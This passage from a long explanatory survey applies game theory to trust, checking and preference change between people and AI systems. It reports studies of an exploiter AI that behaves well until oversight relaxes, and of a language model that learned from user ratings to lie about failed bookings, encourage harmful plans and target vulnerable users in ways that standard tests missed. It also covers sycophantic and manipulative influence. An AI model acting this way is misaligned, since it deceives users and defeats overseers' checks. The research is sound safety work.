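| 2.5 | 90% | 79% | 4.9 |
| 2.53 | 87% | 84% | 16 |

At a cost just above 2.53, the stable high level and the unstable level below it meet and disappear, in what is called a saddle-node bifurcation. Reliance then falls to less than 1%. Lowering the cost back to 2.5, or even 2, doesn't restore it, because the low level is stable too. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. Reliance recovers only when the cost falls below about 1.47.

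The share of people relying on the service gives little warning of a collapse, since it falls only from 98% to 87% beforehand. Recovery from small dips slows much more, so a developer or regulator could watch for that. However, a sudden large shock could cause a collapse without any slowing beforehand. Hysteresis can also keep people relying on a service after it becomes less safe. If the added risk raised k from 1 to 2.5, about 90% of people would still be relying on it.

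*Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2010) recommends staying away from such edges, even if that lowers the players' total payoff. Random outside events might otherwise push play over the edge, and restoring the old conditions might not bring it back. Hysteresis can also be useful. In one of the paper's games, gradually introducing and then gradually removing taxes moves both players to a better equilibrium, where they stay. A tax works here because halving a player's payoffs has the same effect on logit choice as doubling T.

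### How a period of exploration can change the outcome

Developers often experiment for a while and then settle on what works best. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) shows that this temporary experimentation can permanently change where both players end up. It uses catastrophe theory, the study of how gradual changes cause sudden jumps.

The paper begins with two reassuring results. A player who uses smooth Q-learning has bounded total regret in any game, if exploring counts as part of the payoff. Play also converges to a set of quantal response equilibria in every weighted potential game, in which the potential function tracks each player's gains up to a scaling factor. But neither result shows which equilibrium the players reach.

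One of their examples is a stag hunt. Two players get 3 each if both hunt a stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 2. Suppose they start by hunting stags together and both gradually explore more. Once the exploration rate T passes about 0.36, the rest point near joint stag hunting disappears, and both switch mostly to hares. When they stop exploring, they continue to hunt hares and get half their original payoff. Leonardos and Piliouras find that enough exploration by just one player has the same effect.

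Exploration leads the players to hunt hares because that is the safer choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do. This property is called risk dominance. In another game studied by Leonardos and Piliouras, the risk-dominant equilibrium is also better for both players, so the same process raises their payoffs from 1 each to 1.5 and 1.8. They prove that the gain or loss from exploration can be arbitrarily large, depending on the game. If the players prefer different equilibria, the result can depend on when and how much each explores.

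This last case matters for AI because one side may be able to experiment more than the other. In an example from *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017), two players get 10 and 2 in one equilibrium and 5 and 4 in the other. They start near the second equilibrium, with T at about 1 for the first player and 2 for the second player. The first player then explores more for a while and returns to its original T. Play moves to the other equilibrium, which raises the first player's average payoff from about 4.2 to 7.3 and lowers the second player's from about 3.3 to 1.5. A developer could gain at users' expense in the same way, and an evaluator who compared only the developer's settings before and after would see no difference.

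Exploration can also get players out of a bad equilibrium. In the full checking game with smooth Q-learning, the rest point near refusal disappears if T rises above about 0.036 for both players. Some users who would normally refuse then check outputs instead. This makes a few more developers careful, which makes checking more attractive. The only remaining rest point is near the spot-check equilibrium, and it still exists if T later falls. A temporary subsidy for checking could have a similar effect.

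Listing the Nash equilibria isn't always enough to find these jumps. Kianercy and Galstyan found games with a single Nash equilibrium in which learning has three rest points, but only at intermediate exploration rates. Two of these don't correspond to any equilibrium of the original game. This can happen when the players explore at different rates, as people and AI systems probably do.

### Larger groups of learners

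Convergence becomes harder to guarantee as more players learn at once. Leonte and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which learning failed to settle with as few as five players when exploration rates were low. In those simulations, everyone's payoff depended on everyone else. Leonte and colleagues instead study networks in which each player interacts only with its neighbours and every connected pair plays the same game. They prove that smooth Q-learning converges to a single quantal response equilibrium if every player has

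T > δ_I × ρ.

Here δ_I measures how far the two players' payoffs in each pair are from cancelling out, and is zero in a zero-sum game. The quantity ρ depends on the network and equals the number of neighbours when every player has the same number. In simulations of sparse networks, play among 200 players settled even at low exploration rates.

The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. In the two-action checking game, it requires T above about 10.8, even though any positive T is enough for stability. Failing the test is therefore not evidence of instability. Stability at a high T isn't necessarily desirable, because players who explore that much choose almost at random.

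### Evidence from people

Leonardos and Piliouras's experiments are simulations, but hysteresis also occurs in the laboratory. In *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Romero (2011) had groups of people repeatedly choose between high and low effort. Each person's payoff was the lowest effort in the group minus c times their own effort, so high effort was worthwhile only if everybody chose it. Romero varied c gradually and compared behaviour at the same value, c = 0.5.

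| How the cost reached 0.5 | High effort |
|---|---|
| Rose from a low level | 85% |
| Fell from a high level | 13% |
| Fell from a high level, then was cut temporarily and restored | 69% |

These are large differences between groups facing identical incentives. The experiment's logit choice model predicts hysteresis when T is below a threshold. The threshold is 25% of the difference between high and low effort for pairs, and it rises towards 37% as groups get larger. Hysteresis should therefore be more common in large groups, if their members are as sensitive to payoffs as members of small ones.

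Romero also cites two earlier experiments that fit this pattern. Weber (2006) found that groups of 12 could sustain high effort if they started small and grew gradually, but never if they started with 12. Brandts and Cooper (2006) found that effort stayed above its original level after a temporary bonus ended.

This is good evidence that temporary changes can have lasting effects on how people coordinate. It is weaker evidence that slow recovery can serve as a warning, because Romero's hypotheses concern which equilibrium groups reach, not whether a jump could be predicted. The participants also played with other people, whereas an AI developer can change its system for millions of users at once. Safe and Trusted AI, a British doctoral training centre, has described a PhD project that would look for critical transitions in systems where people repeatedly interact with AI and develop ways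 to predict and prevent them, but the description reports no results.

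## Applying the stability test to populations of users and developers

Users in the checking game have no memory, so they can't reward a developer for a good record or stop using one with a bad record. With memory, they can check less once a developer has earned their trust, and this habit can spread or die out as people copy one another.

### Trust as a habit of checking less

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) studies this habit in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasts 50 rounds on average. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. Finding out what the partner did reduces a player's payoff by 0.25.

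Five strategies spread by imitation in a population of 100. One always cooperates and another always defects. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so it must check every round. A trusting cooperator plays tit-for-tat until the partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, then cooperates and checks only one round in four. An exploiter cooperates until it has earned this trust and then defects.

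Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.75 each per round, while two trusting cooperators earn 0.93. An exploiter earns only 0.21 against a trusting cooperator, who catches it after about four rounds of defection. By the paper's formulas, exploiting a population of trusting cooperators earns more than cooperating with them only if they check less than about one round in 29.

In the simulations, trusting cooperation was the most common strategy when a check reduced a player's payoff by up to about 0.3, and constant defection took over when the reduction was large. When the reduction was small but trusting players rarely checked, exploiters spread, and there was less cooperation than in a population without trust. Exploiters also dominated when relationships were short and the stakes very high.

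Perret and colleagues extend the analysis to games in which cheating is less tempting. Trust raised cooperation most where the temptation was strong. In stag hunts it made little difference unless players sometimes made mistakes, because players who always cooperate can sustain cooperation there without checking their partners. Checking one round in 25 instead of one in four increased cooperation in the games with less temptation but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well until people relax their oversight.

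Defining trust as reduced monitoring lets researchers measure it by counting checks, without knowing what either side is thinking. But a user who has stopped checking because it is too difficult also counts as trusting, so a rise in measured trust isn't necessarily good.

### The players in *Trust or Check?*

Han and colleagues' players all have the same options. Bashir and colleagues instead model separate populations of users and developers, who meet in pairs for ten rounds. A developer is either safe or unsafe throughout. A user follows one of five strategies:

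- Always use the system, without checking.
- Never use it.
- Tit-for-tat: use it in the first round, check every round, and use it again only if it was safe.
- Trusting: start with tit-for-tat, but after three safe rounds in a row, keep using the system and check only one round in four.
- Distrustful: start with tit-for-tat, but after three unsafe rounds in a row, stay away and check only one round in four.

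A trusting or distrustful user who finds that the developer's conduct has changed goes back to tit-for-tat.

The payoffs are the ones used to set the numbers in the checking game, plus a penalty v that an unsafe developer incurs whenever someone uses its system. The table shows average payoffs per round, with the user's first, when each check lowers the checker's payoff by 0.5 and v is 0.1.

| User | Developer safe | Developer unsafe |
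|---|---|---|
| Always use | (4, 3.5) | (−0.8, 3.9) |
| Never use | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Tit-for-tat | (3.5, 3.5) | (−0.58, 0.39) |
| Trusting | (3.76, 3.5) | (−0.58, 0.39) |
| Distrustful | (3.5, 3.5) | (−0.32, 0.39) |

The last three strategies are conditional, because a user following any of them stops using the system after one unsafe round. An unsafe developer therefore earns a tenth as much from a conditional user as from one who always uses its system.

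### When safety pays

Let x be the share of users who always use the system and s the share who are conditional. If b is the value of a sale, c the cost of safety and r the number of rounds, the paper's payoffs imply that safety is more profitable when

v·x + [b − (b − v)/r]·s > c.

With the settings above, this becomes 0.1x + 3.61s > 0.5. A conditional user therefore adds about 36 times as much to developers' incentive to be safe as a user who always uses the system. If nobody refuses outright, developers prefer to be safe when more than 11.4% of users are conditional.

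Longer relationships strengthen this effect. When all users are conditional, being unsafe pays only if

b − r(b − c) > v,

or 4 − 3.5r > v with these numbers. In a one-round relationship, any penalty below 0.5 satisfies the condition. With two rounds the left side is −3, and with ten it is −31, so being unsafe doesn't pay even without a penalty. Bashir and colleagues derive this condition but draw the opposite conclusion from it, writing that unsafe strategies remain attractive in longer relationships unless penalties grow too. Their algebra supports the usual logic of repeated games, in which a longer future makes good conduct more valuable. A penalty is needed for a different reason, which is that conditional users may stop checking.

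### Which outcomes are stable

Bashir and colleagues apply the stability test to the replicator equations for both populations. They find three simple outcomes that can be stable:

- Nobody uses AI and all developers are unsafe. This is stable if unsafe AI harms its users.
- Everybody uses unsafe AI. This is stable if unsafe AI still benefits its users and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
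- Everybody uses safe AI without checking. This is stable if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

The first two can't both be stable in the same setting, since unsafe AI either harms users or benefits them. In the main setting it harms them, so non-use is always stable. A penalty above 0.5 makes universal safe use stable as well, but doesn't guarantee that the populations will reach it.

Suppose the penalty is 1 and there are no conditional users. Developers then move towards safety only if more than half of users use AI, and users move towards AI only if more than a sixth of developers are safe. The state with both shares exactly at these levels is a tipping point. The paper gives conditions under which this state would be stable, but two of its eigenvalues are equal and opposite, so small disturbances grow. Conditional users make the good outcome easier to reach. If all users of AI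 were conditional, developers would move towards safety once 13.5% of people used AI.

Non-use remains stable partly because the payoff table imposes no penalty on a developer with no customers, so such a developer saves 0.5 by being unsafe. If the regulator instead penalised the release of an unsafe system, whether or not anyone used it, a penalty above 0.5 would make even a developer without customers prefer safety. Users would then have a reason to come back. However, the regulator couldn't rely on user complaints to detect unsafe systems, because there would be no users.

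The model also assumes that someone enforces the penalty. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), an earlier model in which trust simply means adopting a system, includes regulators as a third population. It finds that safe AI and user trust require regulators to have an incentive to regulate well. Users can provide that incentive by basing their trust on how effective the regulators are, provided that regulation isn't too expensive to carry out.

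### Cycles and collapse when the penalty is low

Bashir and colleagues simulate the replicator equations with a penalty of 0.1, starting with equal shares of every strategy. They report that developers quickly became safe when the checking cost was low, but cycled between safe and unsafe conduct when it was 0.5. At a cost of 1, most users stopped checking at first, developers became unsafe, and use of AI collapsed.

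In the first result, with a penalty of 0.1, universal safe use fails the paper's own stability condition. If checking lowers a user's payoff at all, users who skip it do slightly better when developers are safe. Once fewer than 11.4% of users are conditional, unsafe developers begin to spread. Full safety can therefore last only if checking doesn't lower users' payoffs.

The tipping point described above can't exist at a penalty of 0.1, because the share of people who always use AI would have to be 0.5/0.1, or 500%. It therefore can't explain the cycles, although the paper links the two. Other rest points of the equations can explain them. At these points, most people always use AI and the rest follow one conditional strategy. Bashir and colleagues rule these points out, but their reasons fail when unsafe AI harms users. The next table shows the rest points that the other strategies can't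 invade. In the equations, play circles around such a point, and the averages of play over a full cycle match the values shown.

| Cost of a check | Conditional users | Their strategy | Safe developers | Average payoff to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.4% | Trusting | 93% | 3.66 |
| 0.5 | 11.4% | Distrustful | 49% | 1.56 |
| 1 | 11.4% | Distrustful | 20% | 0.14 |

As in the checking game, raising the cost of checking makes developers less safe without changing how many users check. The table also suggests why use collapsed at a cost of 1. Using AI without checking is worthwhile only if at least a sixth of developers are safe, and the average share is barely above that. A large swing takes the share well below a sixth, so users stop using AI, and non-use is stable. The paper's main policy advice, to keep the cost of checking low and penalties meaningful, still holds after these corrections.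 A low checking cost alone keeps developers mostly safe, but it doesn't make safety stable.

### Other ways of learning

The replicator equations describe infinitely large populations. Bashir and colleagues also simulate populations of 100 users and 100 developers, in which chance matters more. Each person compares payoffs with another member of the same population and is more likely to copy someone with a higher payoff, but even an advantage of 4 raises the probability of copying only from 50% to 60%. Occasionally somebody tries a new strategy at random, and it either takes over the population or disappears before anyone tries another.

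According to the paper's formula for the chance of a takeover, safety breaks down after users stop checking. If all users play tit-for-tat and all developers are safe, one unsafe developer has practically no chance of taking over. But a user who never checks has a 1.6% chance if a check costs 0.1 and a 9.5% chance if it costs 1, compared with 1% for a strategy that spreads by luck alone. Once nobody checks, an unsafe developer's chance rises to 4%. If users start with the trusting strategy instead, a user who never checks is less likely to take over, with chances of 1.3% and 4.7% at the same two costs, because trusting users save less by giving up checks.

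In these simulations, adding the trusting and distrustful strategies increased the use of AI at every checking cost. High adoption is poor evidence of safety, because when unsafe AI still gave users a small benefit, most people used AI regardless, and developers acted safely only under a strong penalty.

The third method replaces imitation with reinforcement learning. Each of 100 users and 100 developers keeps a score for every strategy, usually plays the one with the highest score, and tries a random one 1% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1, these learners coped better with high checking costs. At a cost of 1, enough users kept the trusting strategy to deter most developers from being unsafe, and full collapse occurred only at a cost of 2.

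This result depends heavily on how the learners are set up. When they tried random strategies 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. When they learned four times as fast and explored only 0.1% of the time, every developer was unsafe at a cost of 1. Exploration helps because it keeps some conditional users in the population. When users explore 10% of the time, random choice alone makes 6% of them conditional, more than half the share needed to keep developers safe.

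Bashir and colleagues present the agreement between their three methods as a strength, and it does show that the importance of cheap checks isn't limited to one learning rule. But all three methods use the same payoff table, so their agreement isn't evidence that the table describes real users or firms, and none of the learners were people.

### How sensible delegation becomes a trap

In the cycles above, checks by about one user in nine keep developers mostly safe for everybody, but each of these users would save money by leaving the checks to others. Hila studies the choice between delegating and verifying, which involves a similar conflict.

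A user can be modeled as choosing among five policies. She can work out the reasoning herself, develop an answer jointly with the AI, audit each output before using it, decide how closely to check based on the stakes, or accept outputs by default. She switches policies as her trust changes, as she notices errors, and as verification becomes more or less burdensome. A user who wants to produce a lot quickly may settle into accepting outputs by default, because she then rarely looks for errors and finds few reasons to change.

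Other people's choices can then hold her there. Hila writes the value of delegating, when n people do it, as

U(n) = P(n)/C + g·n,

where P is the quality of the results, C is the effort required, and g is what each person gains from working the same way as one more other person. Quality eventually falls as n rises, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

Hila gives no numbers, so suppose that n is the share of an office that delegates and that g is 0.5. Delegated work requires effort of 0.5, and its quality falls from 0.9 when nobody else delegates to 0.5 when everybody does. Verified work always has a quality of 1 but requires effort of 0.8. The payoffs are then

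- delegating: (0.9 − 0.4n)/0.5 + 0.5n = 1.8 − 0.3n
- verifying: 1/0.8 + 0.5(1 − n) = 1.75 − 0.5n.

Delegating gives a person a higher payoff whatever the others do, so everyone delegates and gets 1.5. If everyone had verified, each would have got 1.75. The first person to delegate gains only 0.05, but once everyone delegates, a person who goes back to verifying loses 0.25. Hila calls this kind of trap sociotechnical lock-in.

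He proposes two remedies: discussion among users and rules set by institutions. In this example, discussion alone would fail unless people felt bound by their agreement, because each would still gain by breaking it. Suppose the employer imposes a charge of 0.15 on unverified work. This keeps everybody verifying if they still do, but changes nothing if everybody already delegates, because delegating is still better by 0.1. An agreement to start verifying together would now work, since nobody gains by delegating once more than half of the office verifies. Without such an agreement, the charge would have to exceed 0.25, so a rule needs to be stricter if it is introduced after people have become used to delegating.

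Hila also thinks that a persistent minority of careful users could prevent complete lock-in. The 11.4% threshold gives this idea some support, but careful users protect others only because developers lose sales when those users leave. A minority that quietly corrects errors for its own use would not protect others.

### What the models leave out

Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out competing developers. In it, a dissatisfied user can stop using AI but can't switch to a rival, and a developer that becomes safe when nobody uses AI gains no customers. If users could recognise a safe newcomer, it would profit once more than one in eight tried it, so competition could bring users back. If they couldn't recognise it, competition on price might instead make safety harder to afford.

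Developers in the model also can't change their conduct partway through a relationship, so the model has no equivalent of Han and colleagues' exploiter. This omission matters little when trusting users check one round in four, because a developer that was safe for three rounds and then unsafe would earn about 2.4 per round from such a user, compared with 3.5 for staying safe. But switching would earn more than staying safe if the user checked less often than about one round in 27, as many people who accept outputs by default probably do.

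Averages can hide harm that falls on a few people. Suppose an unsafe system gives 90% of its users a benefit of 0.4 and the other 10% a loss of 11.6. The average is −0.8, the same as in the model, which predicts that everyone will eventually refuse unsafe AI if the penalty is low. But the 90% who benefit would have no reason to leave, and developers would have no reason to become safe. The model also ignores harm to people who never use the system.

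Non-use always has a payoff of 0 in the model, so anyone can leave without loss. Many people can't, for example because their employer requires the system or because it holds years of their records. Suppose a user would lose more per round by going without the system than the 0.8 she loses by using an unsafe version. She then keeps using it, and conditional strategies stop being worthwhile because refusing the system hurts her more than using it. Universal use of harmful AI is then stable whenever the penalty is below 0.5, whereas the original model allows this only when unsafe AI benefits its users. A penalty above 0.5 would make universal safe use the only stable outcome, so safety for these users depends entirely on the penalty.

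## Modelling AI systems that change what people want

The games so far have held people's payoffs fixed or changed them from outside the game. A user could check less or copy her neighbours, but a careful output was worth 4 to her in every round. Even the machine that steered people in Chasnov and colleagues' experiments did not change their costs. A recommender system, a tutor or a companion chatbot may change what its user likes, and her payoffs then depend on what the system has already done.

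Equilibrium is a weaker test of safety when an AI system changes what users want, because an equilibrium depends only on the players' current payoffs. If the system has changed those payoffs, a user can be content with an outcome she would once have tried to avoid, and a satisfaction survey won't reveal the problem.

### Letting the payoff function change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, propose a model they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). A Markov decision process is a stochastic game with only one decision-maker, here the AI. A DR-MDP has five parts:

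- a set of world states, s
- a set of cognitive states, θ, each covering everything in the person that affects her judgements, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions, a, for the AI
- the probability of each next pair (s′, θ′), given s, θ and a
- a payoff function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state.

In an assistance game, the person's preferences θ are fixed, but in these models the AI's actions can change them. The process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under the payoff functions of every θ the person could come to have. Treating θ as part of the state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because someone still has to decide whether to judge the result by the person's preferences before the change, their preferences after it, or neither.

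Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a policy influences someone if it changes the probabilities of her future cognitive states from what they would be if the AI did nothing. "Doing nothing" is hard to define for a system already in daily use, but a randomly chosen group without access can serve as a rough baseline. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites one such experiment, in which people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being.

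### Two policies for Bob

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist in the next round, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His payoffs depend on his state.

| Bob's cognitive state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

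Bob starts in his natural state. The next table compares never influencing him with always influencing him, over two rounds and over ten. It scores each policy in three ways, using his initial preferences (the payoffs he starts with, applied to every round), his current preferences (the payoffs he has in each round), and his final preferences (the payoffs he ends up with, applied to every round).

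| Standard | Never, 2 rounds | Always, 2 rounds | Never, 10 rounds | Always, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 20 | −200 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Current preferences | 20 | 0 | 100 | 800 |
| Final preferences | 20 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |

Initial preferences always favour leaving Bob alone, and final preferences always favour influencing him. Current preferences favour leaving him alone in a short interaction and influencing him in a longer one, because he loses 100 in the first round and gains 100 in every later round. With discounting, current preferences favour influencing him when δ is above 0.55. Patience therefore gives the system a reason to manipulate Bob, whereas in the repeated checking game it gave the developer a reason to be careful.

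Letting Bob cancel the service after any round, for a payoff of 0 from then on, doesn't help. By the time he can cancel, he values the service at 100 per round, so he stays. If the system maximises his current payoffs, neither side then gains by changing its policy.

A fourth standard is based on what Bob would endorse on reflection. Kanwal and Tran would reject a policy if the person's final self is too dissatisfied with what happened, compared with readily available alternatives. Both policies pass this test, because influenced Bob wouldn't change any round, and neither would natural Bob if the system had left him alone. This form of reflective endorsement therefore permits the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Kanwal and Tran combine it with other constraints, including a limit on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, and in this example only that limit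 could rule out influencing Bob.

In another version, the standard is what Bob would want if he were fully informed and calm. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can observe him in that state, so a designer who uses this standard has to guess what he would want, and which policy ranks best depends on that guess.

### Why no standard works everywhere

Serving people's initial preferences can trap them, even though it looks like the safe choice. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and if he recovers by chance, it will try to convert him back. Serving initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, which has a payoff of −10 per round under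 his new preferences.

Developers often choose a standard implicitly, through the training method. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to using current preferences, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The usual way of training language models on human ratings comes closer to using final preferences, because people rate a reply after reading it. A flattering or misleading reply can therefore improve its own rating.

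Training a system to look only one round ahead would stop it from converting Bob when it is scored by his current preferences, but can encourage other kinds of influence. Such a system will choose clickbait, which earns a click now but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system that looks further ahead may learn to avoid it.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a stricter standard, ParetoUD. It allows a policy only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Among these policies, it picks a Pareto efficient one, counting each self as a separate person. It would allow a language course that the student wants beforehand and is glad to have taken afterwards, but in Bob's case it allows only inaction.

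That seems right for Bob but wrong in another case with the same numbers. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants the nudges, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would side with the influenced Diana and the natural Bob, but no formula that uses only the payoffs and transition probabilities can give both answers, because the two problems are mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards in all and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

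### Manipulation learned from user feedback

A system can learn to manipulate people without any developer intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones with the updated model, and repeated this until ratings stopped improving. They used 128,000 starting prompts in four settings.

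| Setting | Starting prompts | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 76,800 | Encourage drug use, theft or violence if the user wanted to hear it |
| Booking a ticket | 12,800 | Claim that a failed booking had worked, or put the user off the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | 25,600 | Leave out the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | 12,800 | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

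The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of such users to 2%. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such targeting is easy to miss. If a model harmed every user in a vulnerable 2% and nobody else, a random sample of 50 conversations would contain no harm 36% of the time. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the targeting, since the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

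The remedies had limited success. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's test scores. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

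All the users were simulated, and the researchers set them up to reward harmful replies. The results therefore show what training can find if such users exist, but not how common such users are. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm.

Most of the results also concern how users rate the model more than what they want. The therapy users already wanted encouragement, and the model learned to supply it. Only the advice setting is close to Bob's case, because the model moved undecided users towards a harmful choice that they then rated well.

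### Sycophancy as a feedback loop

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true. Training on ratings can produce it. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for well-being, argues that models trained on ratings that reward affirmation learn to endorse users' beliefs when they should only offer emotional support. A feedback loop can then form within a conversation if the user treats the model's agreement as evidence and returns with a stronger version of the belief.

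*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models this second loop with a user who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She can still become confident of something false, even if the chatbot makes only true statements. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the evidence on a question is evenly balanced, and each fact doubles the odds of the side it supports. If the chatbot mentions three facts on the user's side and none on the other, and she takes them for a fair sample, her confidence rises from 50% to 89%.

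Warning users about sycophancy is also not enough to prevent severe spirals. In simulations with a truthful chatbot and a user who knew it might be sycophantic, these spirals were still significantly more common than with an unbiased chatbot once the paper's sycophancy parameter reached 0.2. The simulated user reasons perfectly, so the result is evidence against blaming such spirals on users' gullibility.

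*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models the user and the assistant as a feedback system with two stable belief states, one of them delusional. Outside evidence can move the user out of the delusional state if it is strong and credible enough to overcome the feedback. The earlier example of reliance on a shared service follows the same pattern.

Both papers are mathematical, and they concern beliefs more than preferences, although θ in a DR-MDP includes both. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) cites clinical reports of delusions associated with long chatbot conversations, but says that researchers know little about how AI agents can reshape preferences. Better tests would help, since most sycophancy tests, according to *CoMPASS* (2026), use a single exchange and so can't measure an effect that builds up. *CoMPASS* tests longer conversations for a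 related harm, in which a chatbot strengthens a user's emotional attachment to it. This can happen without flattery or false agreement.

### Robots that maintain their influence

People can also learn to resist influence. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* reports tests in which 45 people online and ten in a driving simulator each met an autonomous car 36 times. The car treated every meeting as a separate Stackelberg game and tried to slow the human down. It succeeded at first, but by the end the online participants gave way less often and the simulator drivers got further along the road.

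The framework therefore gives the human two hidden variables. The first, z, is her current strategy, such as driving defensively. The second, φ, is the rule by which she changes strategy, such as slowing down when the car merges. Both can change from round to round:

next z = g(s, robot's action, human's action, z, φ)

next φ = f(s, robot's action, human's action, φ).

The robot can't observe z or φ, so it assigns a probability to each possibility, updates these probabilities from what she does, and chooses actions for their effect on the whole series of encounters. The Stackelberg car is a special case that leaves out φ.

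The researchers compared the two approaches over 100 encounters on a simulated highway. The simulated driver switched from following to leading if the car had merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters, and switched back after a crash. The new controller slowed her down more than the Stackelberg one did, with fewer collisions and a higher payoff for the car. The test favoured the new controller, though, because the controller's possible values of φ, leading and following, were the same two roles the simulated driver switched between.

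Twenty people then drove 60 times with each of three controllers: the new one, the Stackelberg one, and a Stackelberg one with random noise added. The new controller held drivers back most, on a highway and at an intersection. It had the fewest collisions at the intersection, but on the highway it had no fewer than the noisy controller. Participants found it the hardest to predict and said they changed their driving more because of it.

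In another study, 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone. A simplified version of the framework varied how close people had to come before the drone gave way, so that they couldn't work out its aims. Over 25 encounters, this drone spent less time backing away than a Stackelberg drone did. Both studies seem to treat repeated encounters with the same person as independent, so their results are probably less certain than reported.

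This framework defines influence as changing the human's policy in a way that raises the robot's payoff, regardless of the effect on the human's own payoff. In the driving study, for example, the car gained by slowing down people who earned points for making progress. Because the points system stayed the same throughout, the experiments show that a robot can keep changing what people do, but not that it changed what they wanted.

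### Whether influence can be legitimate

Kanwal and Tran argue that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, so the task is to govern it. People form their preferences through experience, tools and other people, so they have no uninfluenced preferences for an AI system to preserve. Societies also change preferences on purpose, as when schools try to teach fairness or health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. Kanwal and Tran therefore consider ParetoUD too conservative, because it would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

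Critics focus on how AI systems change what people want. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes stealth influence, in which a warm tone, the order of the options or gentle repetition makes a choice feel like the user's own. Users don't defend themselves against pressure they haven't noticed, so their agreement isn't evidence that the decision was theirs. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) applies similar reasoning to social robots and concludes that even well-informed people haven't consented if the decision wasn't truly theirs. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents also opposed AI that tries to influence users, mainly because they wanted to decide for themselves or worried about bias.

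The two sides disagree most about whether later approval can justify a change in what someone wants. Bob's case suggests that approval alone can't, because the system produced the preferences behind the approval. A particular influence also isn't acceptable just because some influence is unavoidable. A tutor has to present ideas in some order, but it doesn't have to hide its reasons. The critics' argument applies much less to influence that a person has asked for and can stop. If Diana asks her trainer to nudge her when she is tired, and can withdraw the request at any time, the nudges are neither hidden nor imposed.

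A DR-MDP can't easily express this difference, because its payoff functions don't assign a value to how one cognitive state turns into another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model so that they can. Bob could then accept changing his mind after hearing the evidence on both sides, and still object to a system that changed it by choosing what he saw.

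## Testing the predictions on people and on language models

The proofs and simulations in earlier sections predict what players would do if a model's assumptions were true. Experiments can show whether people and AI systems behave that way.

### How to test a game model

A good test has four steps:

- Write down the predicted play before collecting any data.
- Change one parameter and keep everything else the same.
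- Have the same players play many rounds, so that they have time to learn.
- Compare the prediction with those of simple rival models.

In the checking game, for example, an experimenter could double the cost of a check. In the spot-check equilibrium, users would check as often as before, but developers would be careless twice as often. A simple rival model, in which people do less of anything that becomes more expensive, predicts less checking. The experimenter could then restore the old cost of a check and double the developer's cost of care from 0.5 to 1. In equilibrium, checking would double to 1/4 and carelessness would be at its original rate of 1/8, whereas the rival model predicts more carelessness.

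Experiments also need enough rounds, because play in the checking game can go through long cycles, and researchers who see only part of a cycle could mistake it for a trend. They still need many pairs of players, because choices by the same pair depend on one another. Fifty rounds from one pair therefore reveal much less about people in general than one round from each of 50 pairs.

### People playing learning algorithms

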